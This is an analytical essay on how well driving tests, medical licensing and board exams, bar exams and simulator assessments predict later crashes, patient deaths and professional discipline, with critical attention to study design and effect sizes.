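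The result doesn't depend entirely on the cut-off. Each extra second a driver took to respond to the hazards was associated with a 21% higher risk of a crash in the following year. Drivers who failed also had 17% more active crashes before the test. These past crashes support the idea that the test picks up a lasting difference between drivers, and they suggest that a licensing agency could learn something similar from a driver's record, if the driver has one.

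Not every study has found the link. Raftery and Wundersitz describe a Californian study by Thomas and colleagues (2016) of drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test. The drivers' scores on a hazard perception exercise did not correlate with their police-reported crashes over the next year. The exercise used still pictures, and the study counted crashes from official records instead of drivers' own reports, so it isn't a direct repeat of the Queensland study.

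Directly repeating the Queensland comparison would now be difficult in Australia. Raftery and Wundersitz report that the jurisdictions with a hazard perception test now require it before people may drive alone. It is sensible to test people before they face the danger, but this removes the group the comparison depended on, people who drove alone before passing the test.

### Whether adding or changing a test lowers crashes

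The original case for hazard perception testing in Britain was based partly on the hope that a test would make everyone learn something useful. Researchers at the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) found that training could raise learners' hazard perception scores to the level of experienced drivers. They expected this to reduce accidents, especially in the first two or three years of driving.

Britain added the test to its theory exam in 2002, partway through *Cohort II*, a large Department for Transport study of new drivers. This let Wells and colleagues, who published the results in 2008, compare people who had qualified without the test with people who had passed it. They sent questionnaires to samples of learners recruited between 2001 and 2005, and about 10,000 replied six months after qualifying.

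Two later accounts give very different figures for the reduction in crashes. *Hazard Perception in Driving* (Horswill, 2016) puts it at 11.3% in the year after the test, counting crashes on public roads other than those at low speed. Raftery and Wundersitz put it at 3%, counting crashes that did not involve low-speed manoeuvring and for which the driver accepted some blame. They also report that, among people who passed the new test, the highest scorers had 4.5% fewer such crashes than the lowest scorers.

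The definitions differ slightly, but neither account explains so large a gap. Until someone reconciles the figures, it is better to treat 11.3% as the upper end of the published estimates than as the established effect. Both figures also come from a before-and-after comparison. Wells and colleagues allowed for age, sex, experience and mileage, but anything else that changed for new drivers between 2001 and 2005 could have contributed. Only 49% of the people who received the six-month questionnaire returned it, and women made up a larger share of them than of new drivers in general.

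A later British trial by TRL used a stronger design. Learners were assigned pseudo-randomly, by a rule that should work much like chance, to either the existing road test or a more realistic one that included driving with a satnav. More than 2,500 new drivers reported their collisions over their first six months. According to the government's summary, *The driving test trial*, the type of test made no difference to the share of drivers who crashed or to collisions per 1,000 miles. People who took the new test drove more with a satnav afterwards, and both groups in the trial reported slightly fewer near-collisions.

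The trial was too small to support the conclusion that the hazard perception test worked and the new road test didn't. If one new driver in ten reports a collision, researchers would need about 10,500 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11.3% reduction, and about 155,000 in each group for a 3% reduction. A trial with about 2,500 drivers could rule out a very large improvement, but it could easily miss one as large as the highest estimate for hazard perception.

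The new road test also didn't seem to be any harder than the old one. Learners needed about as many attempts and made about as many faults. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen if the pass mark went up, or if there were no road test.

Some American states might allow that last comparison. The National Academies note that Iowa and Wyoming can waive the road test for learners who complete approved driver education, and that Mississippi can waive it for teenagers whose parents confirm 50 hours of supervised practice. Learners who qualify for a waiver may differ from those who don't, so researchers would need to compare similar people, or look at crashes before and after a state changed its rule. The National Academies found that few places had evaluated their tests, or at least that few had published the results. They found no evidence linking any manoeuvre or procedure to better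 safety, except for computer-based hazard perception tests.

Raftery and Wundersitz suspect that hazard perception tests help mainly by delaying when people start driving alone. Learners who fail spend longer driving under supervision, and the first three to six months of driving alone are the most dangerous. Most of the benefit in the earlier example of 1,000 drivers similarly came from having fewer people on the road. A delay can be useful, but a regulator could also create one without a test by making everybody wait.

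### Why the links are weak

A road test measures whether someone can drive safely with an examiner in the car. Whether they crash later also depends on how they choose to drive. The National Academies suggest that novices behave better in front of an examiner, for instance by keeping to the speed limit and staying off their phones.

For that report, a phone app tracked the driving of more than a thousand teenagers in Washington State, starting when they enrolled in driver education. It recorded an average of 114 instances of phone use per 100 miles and nearly six and a half minutes of distracted driving per hour. Those figures may be too high, because the app may have recorded trips as driving when the teenager was a passenger. Even so, few candidates would pick up a phone during the test, so an examiner would learn almost nothing about how often they do it at other times.

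The same researchers trained a statistical model on 122 items from the road test to predict which of four risk groups a teenager would fall into. The groups were based on speeding, phone use, hard braking and similar events. The model correctly classified 94% of the drivers it was trained on, but only 35.9% of 64 newer drivers. Labeling all 64 as lowest-risk would have been right 39% of the time, because 25 of them were in that group. The National Academies call the model modestly useful and compare its accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing at random among four groups, but that comparison is too generous because the groups were not equally common.

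Despite that result, the road test may still contain information about risk. The model was trained on many test items and few drivers, so it was likely to fit chance patterns, and the 64 newer drivers included only two from the highest-risk group. When the researchers combined the items into 12 broader skills, two predicted risk. Drivers who made errors in lane control and speed at intersections, or in parallel and hill parking, had about 30% higher odds of being in a riskier group. With 12 skills to check, one or two could stand out by chance, and the researchers want others to confirm the finding.

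A British study suggests that the personal qualities linked to passing the driving test are largely different from those linked to having accidents. In *Accident liability of novice drivers*, West and Hall (1998) collected ratings from 809 learners and their instructors before the test, then followed those who passed first time. Learners were more likely to pass if their instructors rated them as skilful and confident and if they had practised for longer. Allowing for mileage, accidents were more common among those who had expressed tolerance for breaking the rules of the road and those more inclined to antisocial behaviour in general.

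West and Hall found only a small overlap between the two sets of predictors. They scored learners on their attitude to bad driving, their own forecast of how safe they would be, and their instructor's forecast of how good a driver they would become. Over six months, the riskiest quarter by this score had five times the accident rate of the safest quarter. The score was built from measures that had predicted accidents in these same drivers, so it would probably predict less well for others. Learners would also have a strong reason to give safer-sounding answers if a licence depended on them. The instructor's forecast is harder to fake because it comes from watching the learner over many lessons.

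A group that does better on the driving test can still have a higher risk of crashing. In Britain, men pass the road test more often than women, but TRL's *Equality in the driving test* reports that men have a higher risk of injury collisions once they start driving.

Crash rates also depend on where and how much people drive, and on their circumstances. In Ohio, new drivers from the tenth of neighbourhoods with the lowest income and education had 176 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year, and those from the highest tenth had 98. Adjusting for age and test history narrows the gap to about 39%, which is as large as the increase expected from four failed road tests. After similar adjustments, drivers licensed at 16 had 19% fewer crashes over the year than those licensed at 18. This may be partly because they were better prepared, since Ohio requires professional training and a long learner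 period only for under-18s, and partly because of limits on when and with whom the youngest can drive.

New drivers also change quickly after the test. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, describe a steep fall in crash rates over roughly the first six months and 1,000 miles of driving alone. They estimate that most learners can learn basic control of a car in about six hours, but that judgement, attention and self-control take far longer. A test result describes the driver on one day near the start of that process. This may be why the link with failed attempts in Ohio was slightly weaker over a year than over two months, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

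Luck further limits the correlation. Ohio's new drivers averaged 0.143 crashes each in their first year. At that rate, by the formula given earlier, even a perfect measure of each driver's underlying risk would correlate only about 0.35 with a year of crashes. The relative risks are a better guide to how useful a test is, but they are also small for most single results.

### Training for the test

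If preparing for a test makes learners better at the test but no safer on the road, a pass predicts safe driving less well than it did when researchers first checked it. Suppose that in the earlier example, coaching helps half of the 200 failing drivers pass without making them any safer. The pass rate would rise from 80% to 90%, but the examiner would prevent only about 12 accidents instead of 24.

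Training can raise hazard perception scores. In the Washington study, teenagers who took an online course raised their average from 39% to 63%, while those who watched car maintenance videos went from 38% to 40%. Both groups answered the same 18 questions before and after, so some of the gain may have come from learning those questions.

The course had mixed effects on the teenagers' driving. Phone use increased over time in both groups, but by less among those who had taken the course. Speeding decreased in both groups, but also by less among the trained teenagers. The National Academies still found some connection between the scores and driving. A ten-point higher score on questions about rear-end collisions was associated with roughly 20% lower odds of being in the highest-risk group, but scores on intersections and curves did not predict risk.

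*Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of training on crashes in a randomised trial in Britain. The researchers offered one group of learners three online modules on hazard perception and offered a control group nothing. Those who completed at least one module needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, which includes the hazard perception clips, compared with 1.37 in the control group. Over their first year of driving, the 769 people offered the training reported about as many collisions as the 925 in the control group.

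The study found better test results but no fewer crashes, as a sceptic would predict, although the two findings come from different comparisons. The result on test attempts covers only people who did some of the training, and they may already have been more diligent. The collision result covers everyone who was offered the training, including many who never started. Weekley and colleagues point out that even a very effective course would have little effect on the average if few people took it. The pandemic also left them with less than half the learners they had planned for. They could not measure collisions separately among those who did the training, because there were too few. In their summary, they say these learners went on to speed less, but the scores printed beside that claim are higher for these learners than for the control group, which would mean they sped more.

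Two other trials that Raftery and Wundersitz describe had different results. In the Californian study by Thomas and colleagues, a 40-minute course improved young drivers' hazard perception but did not lower crashes overall. Trained men had fewer crashes than untrained men. Trained women had slightly more than untrained women, though that increase could be chance. In a 2022 trial by Horswill and colleagues, drivers took a course of six weekly sessions based on videos of real crashes. About two months after the course ended, cameras and motion sensors in their own cars recorded less speeding and heavy braking than in an untrained group.

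The longer course shows that training can change how people drive when nobody is examining them, at least for a couple of months. There is still no good evidence that hazard perception training reduces crashes among new drivers in general. Raftery and Wundersitz warn that it could raise pass rates without lowering crash risk to match, in which case sending people who fail the test to a training course could be counterproductive. They say that nobody has shown this happens and that it needs more research.

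Retakes can weaken a gate in the same way. A learner with a 40% chance of passing on any attempt has a 78% chance of passing at least one of three attempts, even without improving. Queensland and Tasmania allow unlimited attempts at the hazard perception test with no waiting period, and Louisiana lets people take the road test up to twice a day. People may also get better at a test just by repeating it. In one Australian experiment, students who received no training responded 0.12 seconds faster when they took a hazard perception test again an hour later. A waiting period gives learners time to practise driving, though they may not use it.

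### What the latest reviews recommend

Both recent reviews favour hazard perception testing. The National Academies call current American driving tests "largely symbolic events" and recommend adding a hazard perception test before the road test. Raftery and Wundersitz also think these tests have a useful role, but they describe the effect in Britain as somewhat small and the evidence as limited. Their caution fits the record better, because the evidence that hazard perception scores predict crashes comes mainly from three studies, two of which relied on drivers' self-reports.

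The National Academies also want the road test to include a stretch in which the candidate drives without step-by-step directions, and to give more weight to the lane, intersection and parking errors that were associated with risky driving in Washington. They would remove items that candidates rarely fail, such as following and passing other vehicles, because these can't separate safe drivers from dangerous ones. But learners might practise these skills less if they weren't tested, so the researchers suggest still penalising the worst errors of this kind.

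The proposed starting pass mark for the hazard perception test is 63%, the average score of the teenagers who had taken the course. About half of them would have failed. Nobody has shown that drivers who score just above 63% have a lower crash risk than drivers who score just below it. The National Academies ask for studies that compare hazard perception scores with crashes in the first year of driving alone, which would provide a better basis for choosing the mark.

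Agencies also have reasons unrelated to prediction for keeping the pass mark low. In much of the United States, people who can't drive have trouble getting to work or school. A former state licensing official on the expert panel that advised the National Academies argued that the test is meant to check whether people have the skills to operate a car, not necessarily whether they will do so safely. Other panel members saw it as a safety test, and the panel did not agree on what safe driving is. It did agree that setting the threshold is a policy choice in which safety is not always the highest priority.

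## Checking the record of professional licensing and board exams

Doctors give researchers far more outcomes to count than new drivers, most of whom don't crash in their first year. The largest recent American study of new hospital doctors covered about 66 elderly patients per doctor, about two of whom died within a week of admission. Most of these deaths had nothing to do with the doctor, but across thousands of doctors there were enough deaths to show that doctors with better exam scores lose slightly fewer patients.

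American doctors must pass a licensing exam, usually the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), to practise independently. Most then take an exam in their specialty, set by a private board. A doctor who fails the board exam can still practise legally, although many hospitals prefer board-certified staff.

### Board scores and deaths in hospital

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,898 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients, who had finished their training between 2016 and 2018. It linked their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) exam to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

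Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 8.0% lower mortality in the seven days after admission, and 9.3% fewer readmissions in the seven days after discharge, than patients of doctors who scored in the bottom quarter. Overall, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the difference in mortality works out to about 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 4.6. The same calculation gives about 5 fewer readmissions per 1,000.

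After 30 days the relative difference in mortality had shrunk to 3.5%, but by then 88 patients in 1,000 had died, so the gap was still about 3 deaths per 1,000. This suggests that the high scorers did more than postpone deaths by a week or two. The evidence for the 30-day gap is weaker, since its confidence interval almost reaches zero.

Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for the patients' characteristics and the doctors' years of experience. Hospitalists also tend to treat whoever arrives on their shift, so they have little chance to pick easy cases. This makes the study stronger than a simple comparison of high and low scorers, but high scorers could still have had better colleagues or better shifts.

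The study also tested the ratings that supervisors give at the end of residency, the years of hospital training after medical school. These ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had 2.7% higher seven-day mortality than patients of low-rated ones, with an interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. A small benefit is possible, but the study found no sign of one, even for the rating of medical knowledge, which is meant to assess the same knowledge as the exam. One likely reason is that supervisors at different hospitals apply different standards, while the exam is graded to a single standard.

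Four of the six researchers, including Gray, worked for ABIM, which sets the exam. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), a co-author from Harvard said the results confirm that the exam measures knowledge that directly improves outcomes. The study can't establish that the knowledge itself improves outcomes, because nobody assigned it to doctors at random. A conscientious doctor might both study harder for the exam and check on patients more often.

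The study also provides little evidence about the pass mark. About nine in ten first-time candidates pass the ABIM exam, so more than half of the bottom quarter had probably passed. Suppose mortality falls in even steps from the lowest quarter of scores to the highest, and differences in doctors' knowledge cause the decline. About 36.5 in 1,000 patients of the lowest quarter would then die within a week of admission, against 34.5 in 1,000 patients of the other doctors. If the board barred the whole lowest quarter and the other doctors took over their patients, this would prevent about one death per 2,000 admissions, or 1.4% of these deaths.

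That is a much smaller benefit than the driving examiner achieved, mostly by keeping people off the road. Sick people still need a doctor, so when a medical board rejects one, patients benefit only to the extent that the replacement is better. If there is no replacement, patients could end up worse off.

### A test that came after the outcomes

Since 2022, certified doctors have been able to take the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment instead of ABIM's 10-year exam. They answer up to 30 questions a quarter, may look things up, and find out immediately whether they were right. They receive a pass or fail result only after five years.

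ABIM (2025) reported a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions were 5% lower, or 3.1 per 1,000. The relative difference in mortality matches that in the 2024 study, but the absolute difference is larger because more of these patients died, perhaps partly because of the pandemic.

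However, the patients had all been treated in the two years before their doctors started the assessment. ABIM described the study as the first of the assessment's "prognostic implications", but it shows only an association between doctors' scores and their past results. Higher scores probably do predict better later results as well, since medical knowledge changes slowly. But a doctor who had spent those two years on a well-run ward might also have learned the tested material there. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) notes that the researchers compared doctors at the same hospital, which accounts for differences between hospitals but not between teams inside one.

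We can't learn anything about passing or failing from this study either, because it used scores from the doctors' first year, long before any of them could reach the end of a five-year cycle. Gray was again the corresponding author.

### Licensing scores and Bryan Carmody's objections

Research on the USMLE and patient outcomes began with doctors who had trained abroad. In 2014, John Norcini and colleagues reported that patients of international graduates with lower scores had higher mortality a decade later. Norcini and a different group then studied nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and chronic lung disease. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's USMLE score was associated with 5.5% lower odds that a patient died in hospital. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presented this as stronger evidence that the exam tests skills essential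 to patient care.

Bryan Carmody, a paediatrician who writes about medical education, raised nine objections in The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, beginning with the study's funding and access to its data. The researchers were affiliated with the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops the exam, and candidates' fees paid for the study. Outsiders can't repeat the work because they don't have every doctor's scores. Carmody stressed that he wasn't alleging misconduct. He was concerned that researchers make many choices when they build a statistical model, and that those with a stake in the answer may choose differently without noticing.

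He then questioned several of those choices. Norcini's team left out patients who moved between hospitals, which could distort comparisons between small and large hospitals. They didn't explain how they chose which factors to adjust for. They also left out doctors who described themselves as hospitalists, an odd decision in a study of hospital care.

Carmody also thought the effects were small. For about two thirds of doctors, differences in score corresponded to only 0.2 percentage points in mortality, and a score one standard deviation higher went with an average stay less than two hours shorter. His main concern was the assumption that one doctor is responsible for a patient's outcome, when specialists, emergency staff and whoever is on call all share the work. He also pointed out that, in the same model, having a female doctor went with 18% lower odds of death. If the exam result is read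 as causal, this one should be too, and he took that as a sign that the model was missing something important. Lastly, high scores help doctors get into better training programmes, so the training could explain the better results.

Some of these objections are weaker than others. The 2024 study of new internists compared only hospitalists, within the same hospitals, and still found fewer deaths among patients of high scorers. That makes the exclusion of hospitalists less worrying, though the two studies used different exams. Crediting patients to the wrong doctor would normally make a real link look weaker, and could create a false one only if high scorers also tended to have better colleagues. The objection about training programmes matters a great deal for deciding whether a harder exam would save lives, but much less for forecasting which doctors will have better results, because a score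 can predict results well without causing them.

A later study from the NBME is relevant to some of Carmody's complaints, though it does not mention him. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania data with a model that separates differences between patients, doctors and hospitals. The final sample had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. The estimate for the exam score barely changed across the six published models that included it, each with a different set of adjustments. In the last model, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (interval 1% to 11%).

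This largely resolves the complaint about unexplained adjustments, but not the one about replication, because the exam's own researchers reanalyzed the same data, and two of them had also worked on the first study. The paper declares no conflicts of interest. Another surprising result from its model was that patients of international graduates had 17% lower odds of death than patients of American graduates. That difference is nearly three times the one associated with a standard deviation of exam score.

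Abulela and colleagues attribute about 5% of the variation in patients' underlying risk of death to doctors and 12% to hospitals. By a rough estimate from their figures, exam scores account for about 2% of the variance between doctors, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. The model measures risk as the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the remaining differences between doctors have a variance of about 0.20, and a difference of one standard deviation in exam score shifts risk by about 0.06, which adds 0.06², or roughly 0.004, to the variance. The true correlation for all candidates is probably higher because of range restriction.

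They conclude that their results support using the exam to decide who gets a licence. But they acknowledge that they did not test any pass mark, and they studied only doctors who had passed.

### From competence to conduct

Many of the worst things professionals do have little to do with ignorance. A doctor who insults patients or a lawyer who takes clients' money usually knows the rules. A medical or legal exam could therefore test competence well but still not predict conduct well.

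Supervisors' ratings did not help predict deaths, but they do better at predicting patients' complaints and survey answers. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, studied 9,340 doctors in their first year after training. Those whose supervisors had rated them below the graduation target for professionalism and communication had about 1.2 times the odds of a worse complaint record. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that the same two ratings were linked to patients' answers on every survey question about how their doctor behaved and communicated. It also cites a study of general surgeons in which supervisors' ratings had no association with complications. Supervisors seem to notice the same things about how a trainee treats people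 that patients notice later.

In Canada's clinical skills exam, candidates examine and talk to actors playing patients while an examiner marks them. In a 2007 JAMA paper, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues reported on 3,424 doctors who took the exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. Over the following 2 to 12 years, 17% of the doctors had at least one complaint that medical regulators upheld or otherwise kept on file after investigating. Most of these complaints were about communication or quality of care.

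Doctors whose communication scores were two standard deviations lower had 38% more of these complaints, or about 1.2 more per 100 doctors per year. Scores for clinical decision-making on the traditional written exam also predicted complaints. Adding the communication score improved that prediction, so observing candidates with patients provided information that the written exam did not.

Complaints are an imperfect record of conduct because they also depend on the doctor's specialty, how many patients the doctor sees and which patients know how to complain. They also vary with characteristics that no exam measures. In *Sex differences in medico-legal action against doctors*, a systematic review that includes Tamblyn's study, male doctors had nearly two and a half times female doctors' odds of facing legal or regulatory action.

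### Exam scores and discipline of doctors

Discipline by a regulator is rarer than a complaint and usually more serious. Several large studies have found that written exam results are related to discipline, sometimes quite strongly. This suggests that the exams measure more than knowledge, that discipline punishes more than bad character, or both.

| Doctors | Earlier measure | Later outcome | Size of the association |
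|---|---|---|---|
| 66,171 US internists | Low rating for professionalism in residency | Discipline by a state board | 70% higher risk |
| The same internists | Lowest against highest board exam scores | Discipline by a state board | 2.5% disciplined, against 0.0% |
| 164,725 US medical graduates | USMLE Step 2 knowledge score, one standard deviation higher | Discipline by a state board | 25% lower odds |
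| UK doctors taking specialist or GP exams | Score at the 2.5th percentile, against the 97.5th | Sanction by the national regulator | About 12 times as likely |
| 44,290 US surgeons | Failure to gain board certification, against success | Severe action against the licence | About 3 times the rate |

The figures for internists come from Papadakis, Arnold and colleagues, in *Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training and Subsequent Disciplinary Action*. Several of the researchers worked for ABIM. They found that the supervisors' rating and the exam score each predicted discipline, even after allowing for the other. Monica Cuddy and colleagues, mostly from the two organisations that own the USMLE, published the study of medical graduates in 2017. They found that the Step 1 score, which covers basic science, did not improve the prediction once they knew the Step 2 score, which covers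 the care of patients.

*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked exam results to sanctions ranging from a warning to removal from the medical register. The factor of 12 is large partly because it compares the lowest and highest scores. If the effect is even across that range, the odds of a sanction nearly halve with each standard deviation increase in score. Clinical exams, in which candidates deal with patients or actors, predicted sanctions better than multiple-choice papers, which fits the Canadian result.

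A knowledge test might predict discipline for several reasons. Regulators punish some doctors for incompetent care, so part of the outcome depends on knowledge. People who prepare carefully for exams may also keep careful records and turn up on time. Addiction or illness could damage both a doctor's scores and their later conduct. Low scorers may end up in isolated jobs with less support.

How regulators treat doctors could add to the association between exam scores and censure. *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates* (Tiffin, Paton and colleagues, 2017) notes that international graduates in Britain are more likely to face censure than home graduates. They also tend to score lower on British exams. A study that combines the two groups will therefore reflect differences in where doctors trained, and perhaps in how employers and regulators treat them, as well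 as differences in ability.

Discipline is so rare that even a large relative difference in risk does little to identify which doctors will face it. About 1% of the American internists were disciplined. If the 25% difference found for the USMLE applied to that rate, a doctor who scored one standard deviation below average would have a risk of about 1.3%, so about 987 of 1,000 such doctors would not be disciplined during the study.

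Conduct in medical school seems to be a better guide to later discipline. In 2005, Maxine Papadakis and colleagues compared 235 disciplined doctors with 469 others from the same three medical schools. The disciplined doctors had three times the odds of having behaved unprofessionally as students. The researchers estimated that this behaviour could account for 26% of the disciplinary cases, compared with 7% for poor grades in the first two years and 1% for low scores on the medical school admission test. However, they relied on old student files, so they would have found more unprofessional behaviour at a school that recorded every lapse.

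Unusually, researchers could follow the surgeons who had failed, because surgeons without board certification may still hold a licence and so have records to compare. Those who passed after repeated attempts also faced more severe actions than those who passed at once, much like the drivers who needed several road tests. But failing can itself push a surgeon into a worse job, which could account for part of the threefold difference.

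Exam bodies sometimes use such findings to defend more than the evidence supports. Osteopathic doctors, who train in a separate set of American medical schools, have their own licensing exam, COMLEX. When a study linked higher COMLEX scores to less disciplinary action, the exam's owner publicised it while under pressure to justify an expensive in-person part of the exam. In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2020), Carmody asked whether the study showed that patients benefit from that part. A correlation between scores and discipline can't settle this, because it doesn't compare doctors who had to take the in-person test with doctors who didn't. That comparison has since become possible, because both COMLEX and the USMLE suspended their in-person exams during the pandemic and later dropped them.

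### The dispute over lawyers

American lawyers must usually pass a bar exam. For years California's pass mark, 1,440 out of 2,000, was one of the highest in the country. When the state considered lowering it, researchers disagreed about whether this would let in more lawyers who would later harm their clients.

*The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (2019), by Robert Anderson and Derek Muller, found that California lawyers who had done worse on the bar exam were more likely to be disciplined or disbarred over their careers. Anderson and Muller had no access to individual scores, so they relied on indirect measures, which they admitted had only modest predictive power. They urged the State Bar to repeat the analysis with its own records. In 2017, Jeffrey Kinsler had found a similar pattern in Tennessee, where lawyers who needed more attempts to pass were more likely to face discipline, especially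 early in their careers.

Mitchel Winick, Victor Quintanilla and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about policy in *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020). They compared states and found no relationship between a state's pass mark and its rates of complaints, charges or discipline. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021), Kyle Rozema studied lawyers admitted without taking the exam, which four states had allowed for some law graduates until the 1980s. For their first ten years, these lawyers were disciplined about as often as those who had passed the exam. Small differences appeared after a decade and grew to modest ones after two decades.

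These findings conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Low scorers can face more discipline than high scorers even if moving the pass mark by a few points changes very little, because few candidates score between the old mark and the new one. Rozema's study comes closest to measuring the effect of requiring the exam. Its result complicates both sides' arguments, since it found some protection, but so late that what a lawyer knew on exam day is unlikely to explain it.

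The results of all four studies also depend on who gets reported and punished. Lawyers with low scores more often work alone or in small firms, where they handle clients' money themselves and serve individuals who complain to the state bar. A lawyer at a large firm has an accounts department, colleagues who notice missed deadlines, and corporate clients who are more likely to change firms than to file a complaint. Comparisons between states are weaker still because some states pursue misconduct much harder than others.

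California cut its bar exam pass mark from 1,440 to 1,390 in 2020. It then let people who had scored between those marks in the previous five years qualify through supervised practice. The State Bar could test the old pass mark directly by comparing their disciplinary records with those of lawyers who had scored just above 1,440. If the timing Rozema found holds here, a result may take more than a decade.

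### When a written exam predicts well

Written exams predict outcomes best when those outcomes depend on the knowledge tested. In the 2024 study of new internists, the exam predicted deaths and readmissions within seven days, when a correct diagnosis and prompt treatment matter most. It did not predict readmissions within 30 days, which also depend on a patient's home, money and follow-up care. Discipline depends only partly on this knowledge, because regulators punish dishonesty as well as incompetence. Clinical exams and supervisors' ratings help predict it by adding information that written exams lack.

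Researchers also need very large samples to detect effects this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% relative difference in a death rate of 3.5%, they would need about 62,000 admissions in each group, even if every admission were independent. Gray and colleagues had roughly 114,000 per quarter of the score range. A study of a few thousand patients would almost certainly have missed the link.

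The third condition is that someone uses the whole score. In the British data, the risk of a sanction fell steadily across the entire range of marks, with no sudden drop at the pass mark. A pass or fail result doesn't distinguish the narrowest pass from the best paper in the country. If scores follow a bell curve and risk changes evenly with them, a pass mark that fails 10% of candidates cuts the correlation with the outcome to about 58% of its original size, and the share of the variation explained falls by two thirds. The USMLE's correlation of about 0.14 with differences in patient mortality between doctors would drop to 0.08.

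Licensing boards have nevertheless moved towards reporting less detail. The USMLE has reported Step 1 results only as pass or fail since 2022, and Abulela and colleagues want researchers to study how that change affects the exam's predictive power.

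## Checking the record of simulator certification

Clinical exams add to written ones because an examiner can watch the candidate at work. A simulator extends this to events too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road in front of a learner driver or an airliner stalling with passengers aboard. It can present the same event to every candidate, repeat it as often as needed, and record each movement of the controls. The test therefore covers more of the job, but it doesn't necessarily make better predictions.

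### Transfer of training and prediction

Transfer of training means a skill learned in the simulator carries over to the real task. Researchers test for it by comparing people who had the training with people who didn't. They test predictive validity by comparing simulator scores with later accidents.

A simulator can be useful for training people but not for predicting who will have accidents, or the other way round. If an airline trains every pilot until each handles an engine failure perfectly, the training may prevent many accidents, but the pilots' scores will all be the same, so they can't show who is more likely to crash. Conversely, a simulated drive might identify reckless drivers without teaching them anything.

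Kuipers, de Winter and Mulder (2023), in *From fear to forecast*, looked for both effects among Dutch learner drivers. They surveyed 3,627 people, most of whom had taken simulator lessons, and linked some of the answers to scores from those lessons. Of the learners in the top quarter for driving skill, 64% passed the road test first time, compared with 53% in the bottom quarter. The score therefore had some power to predict the result of another test.

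They found no evidence that simulator training made people safer once they had a licence. Learners who took 15 or more simulator lessons did not differ significantly in accidents from those who took three or fewer. That comparison is weak, because learners who expected to struggle may have chosen more lessons. Serious accidents were too rare to analyse. Only 0.4% of respondents reported an accident in their first year that sent somebody to hospital. Kuipers works for the company that supplied the simulators and supported the study.

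The choice of score mattered too. The simulator scored safety separately from skill, based mainly on speeding and following too closely. Learners who had been afraid of driving scored lower on skill but higher on safety. Men needed fewer on-road lessons than women but had clearly worse safety scores. An agency that certified people on skill alone might favour confident drivers who go too fast.

A randomised trial would be a better test of transfer. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes one in Pennsylvania that will assign 999 learners to professional lessons on the road, online hazard training or an unrelated course, then follow them for six months after they get a licence. Each group will have only 333 learners. If one new driver in ten crashed, the training would have to cut crashes by more than half for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the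 effect from crash counts alone.

### Ohio's virtual driving test

In 2017, Ohio began giving licence applicants a virtual driving test just before the road test. The virtual test runs on an ordinary computer with a plug-in steering wheel and pedals. The drive lasts about eight minutes and may include pedestrians at a crossing, a construction zone or a car ahead that brakes suddenly. The program gives directions but doesn't tell the applicant how to respond to the hazards.

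Researchers had already shown that a longer laboratory version could distinguish novices from experienced drivers. Claims Journal (2015) reported that nearly 43% of newly licensed teenagers crashed at least once during the 35-minute simulated drive, compared with 29% of experienced adults. But a licensing agency already knows who is new to driving, so it needs a test that distinguishes between novices.

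During the Ohio pilot, applicants took the road test however badly they had done in the simulator, which avoided range restriction, and the examiners didn't see the simulator results. *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* (Grethlein, Winston and colleagues, 2020) used the simulator recordings to predict the results of 4,308 road tests, of which applicants failed 25.4%. The most accurate model was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 74.6% for predicting that everybody would pass.

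That model flagged only 3.5% of applicants. Nearly three quarters of those flagged failed the road test, but they made up just 10% of all who failed. A lower threshold would have flagged more of the applicants who failed, but also more who passed. Grethlein and colleagues mainly wanted to identify drivers dangerous enough to put an examiner at risk, so they cared more about avoiding false alarms than about finding every weak candidate.

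Walshe, Elliott and colleagues (2022), in *Novel use of a virtual driving assessment to classify driver skill*, later sorted about 33,000 drives into four classes without looking at the road test results. According to *Computerized assessment may identify new drivers at risk for unsafe driving* (2022), a summary by NICHD, the US health institute that helped fund the work, the "No Issues" class was 29% less likely than the average applicant to fail the road test, and the "Minor Issues" class was 11% less likely. The "Major Issues" class was 34% more likely to fail, but the fourth class, which added aggressive driving to poor control, was only 19% more likely. Perhaps some aggressive drivers restrain themselves when an examiner is watching but not during the virtual assessment.

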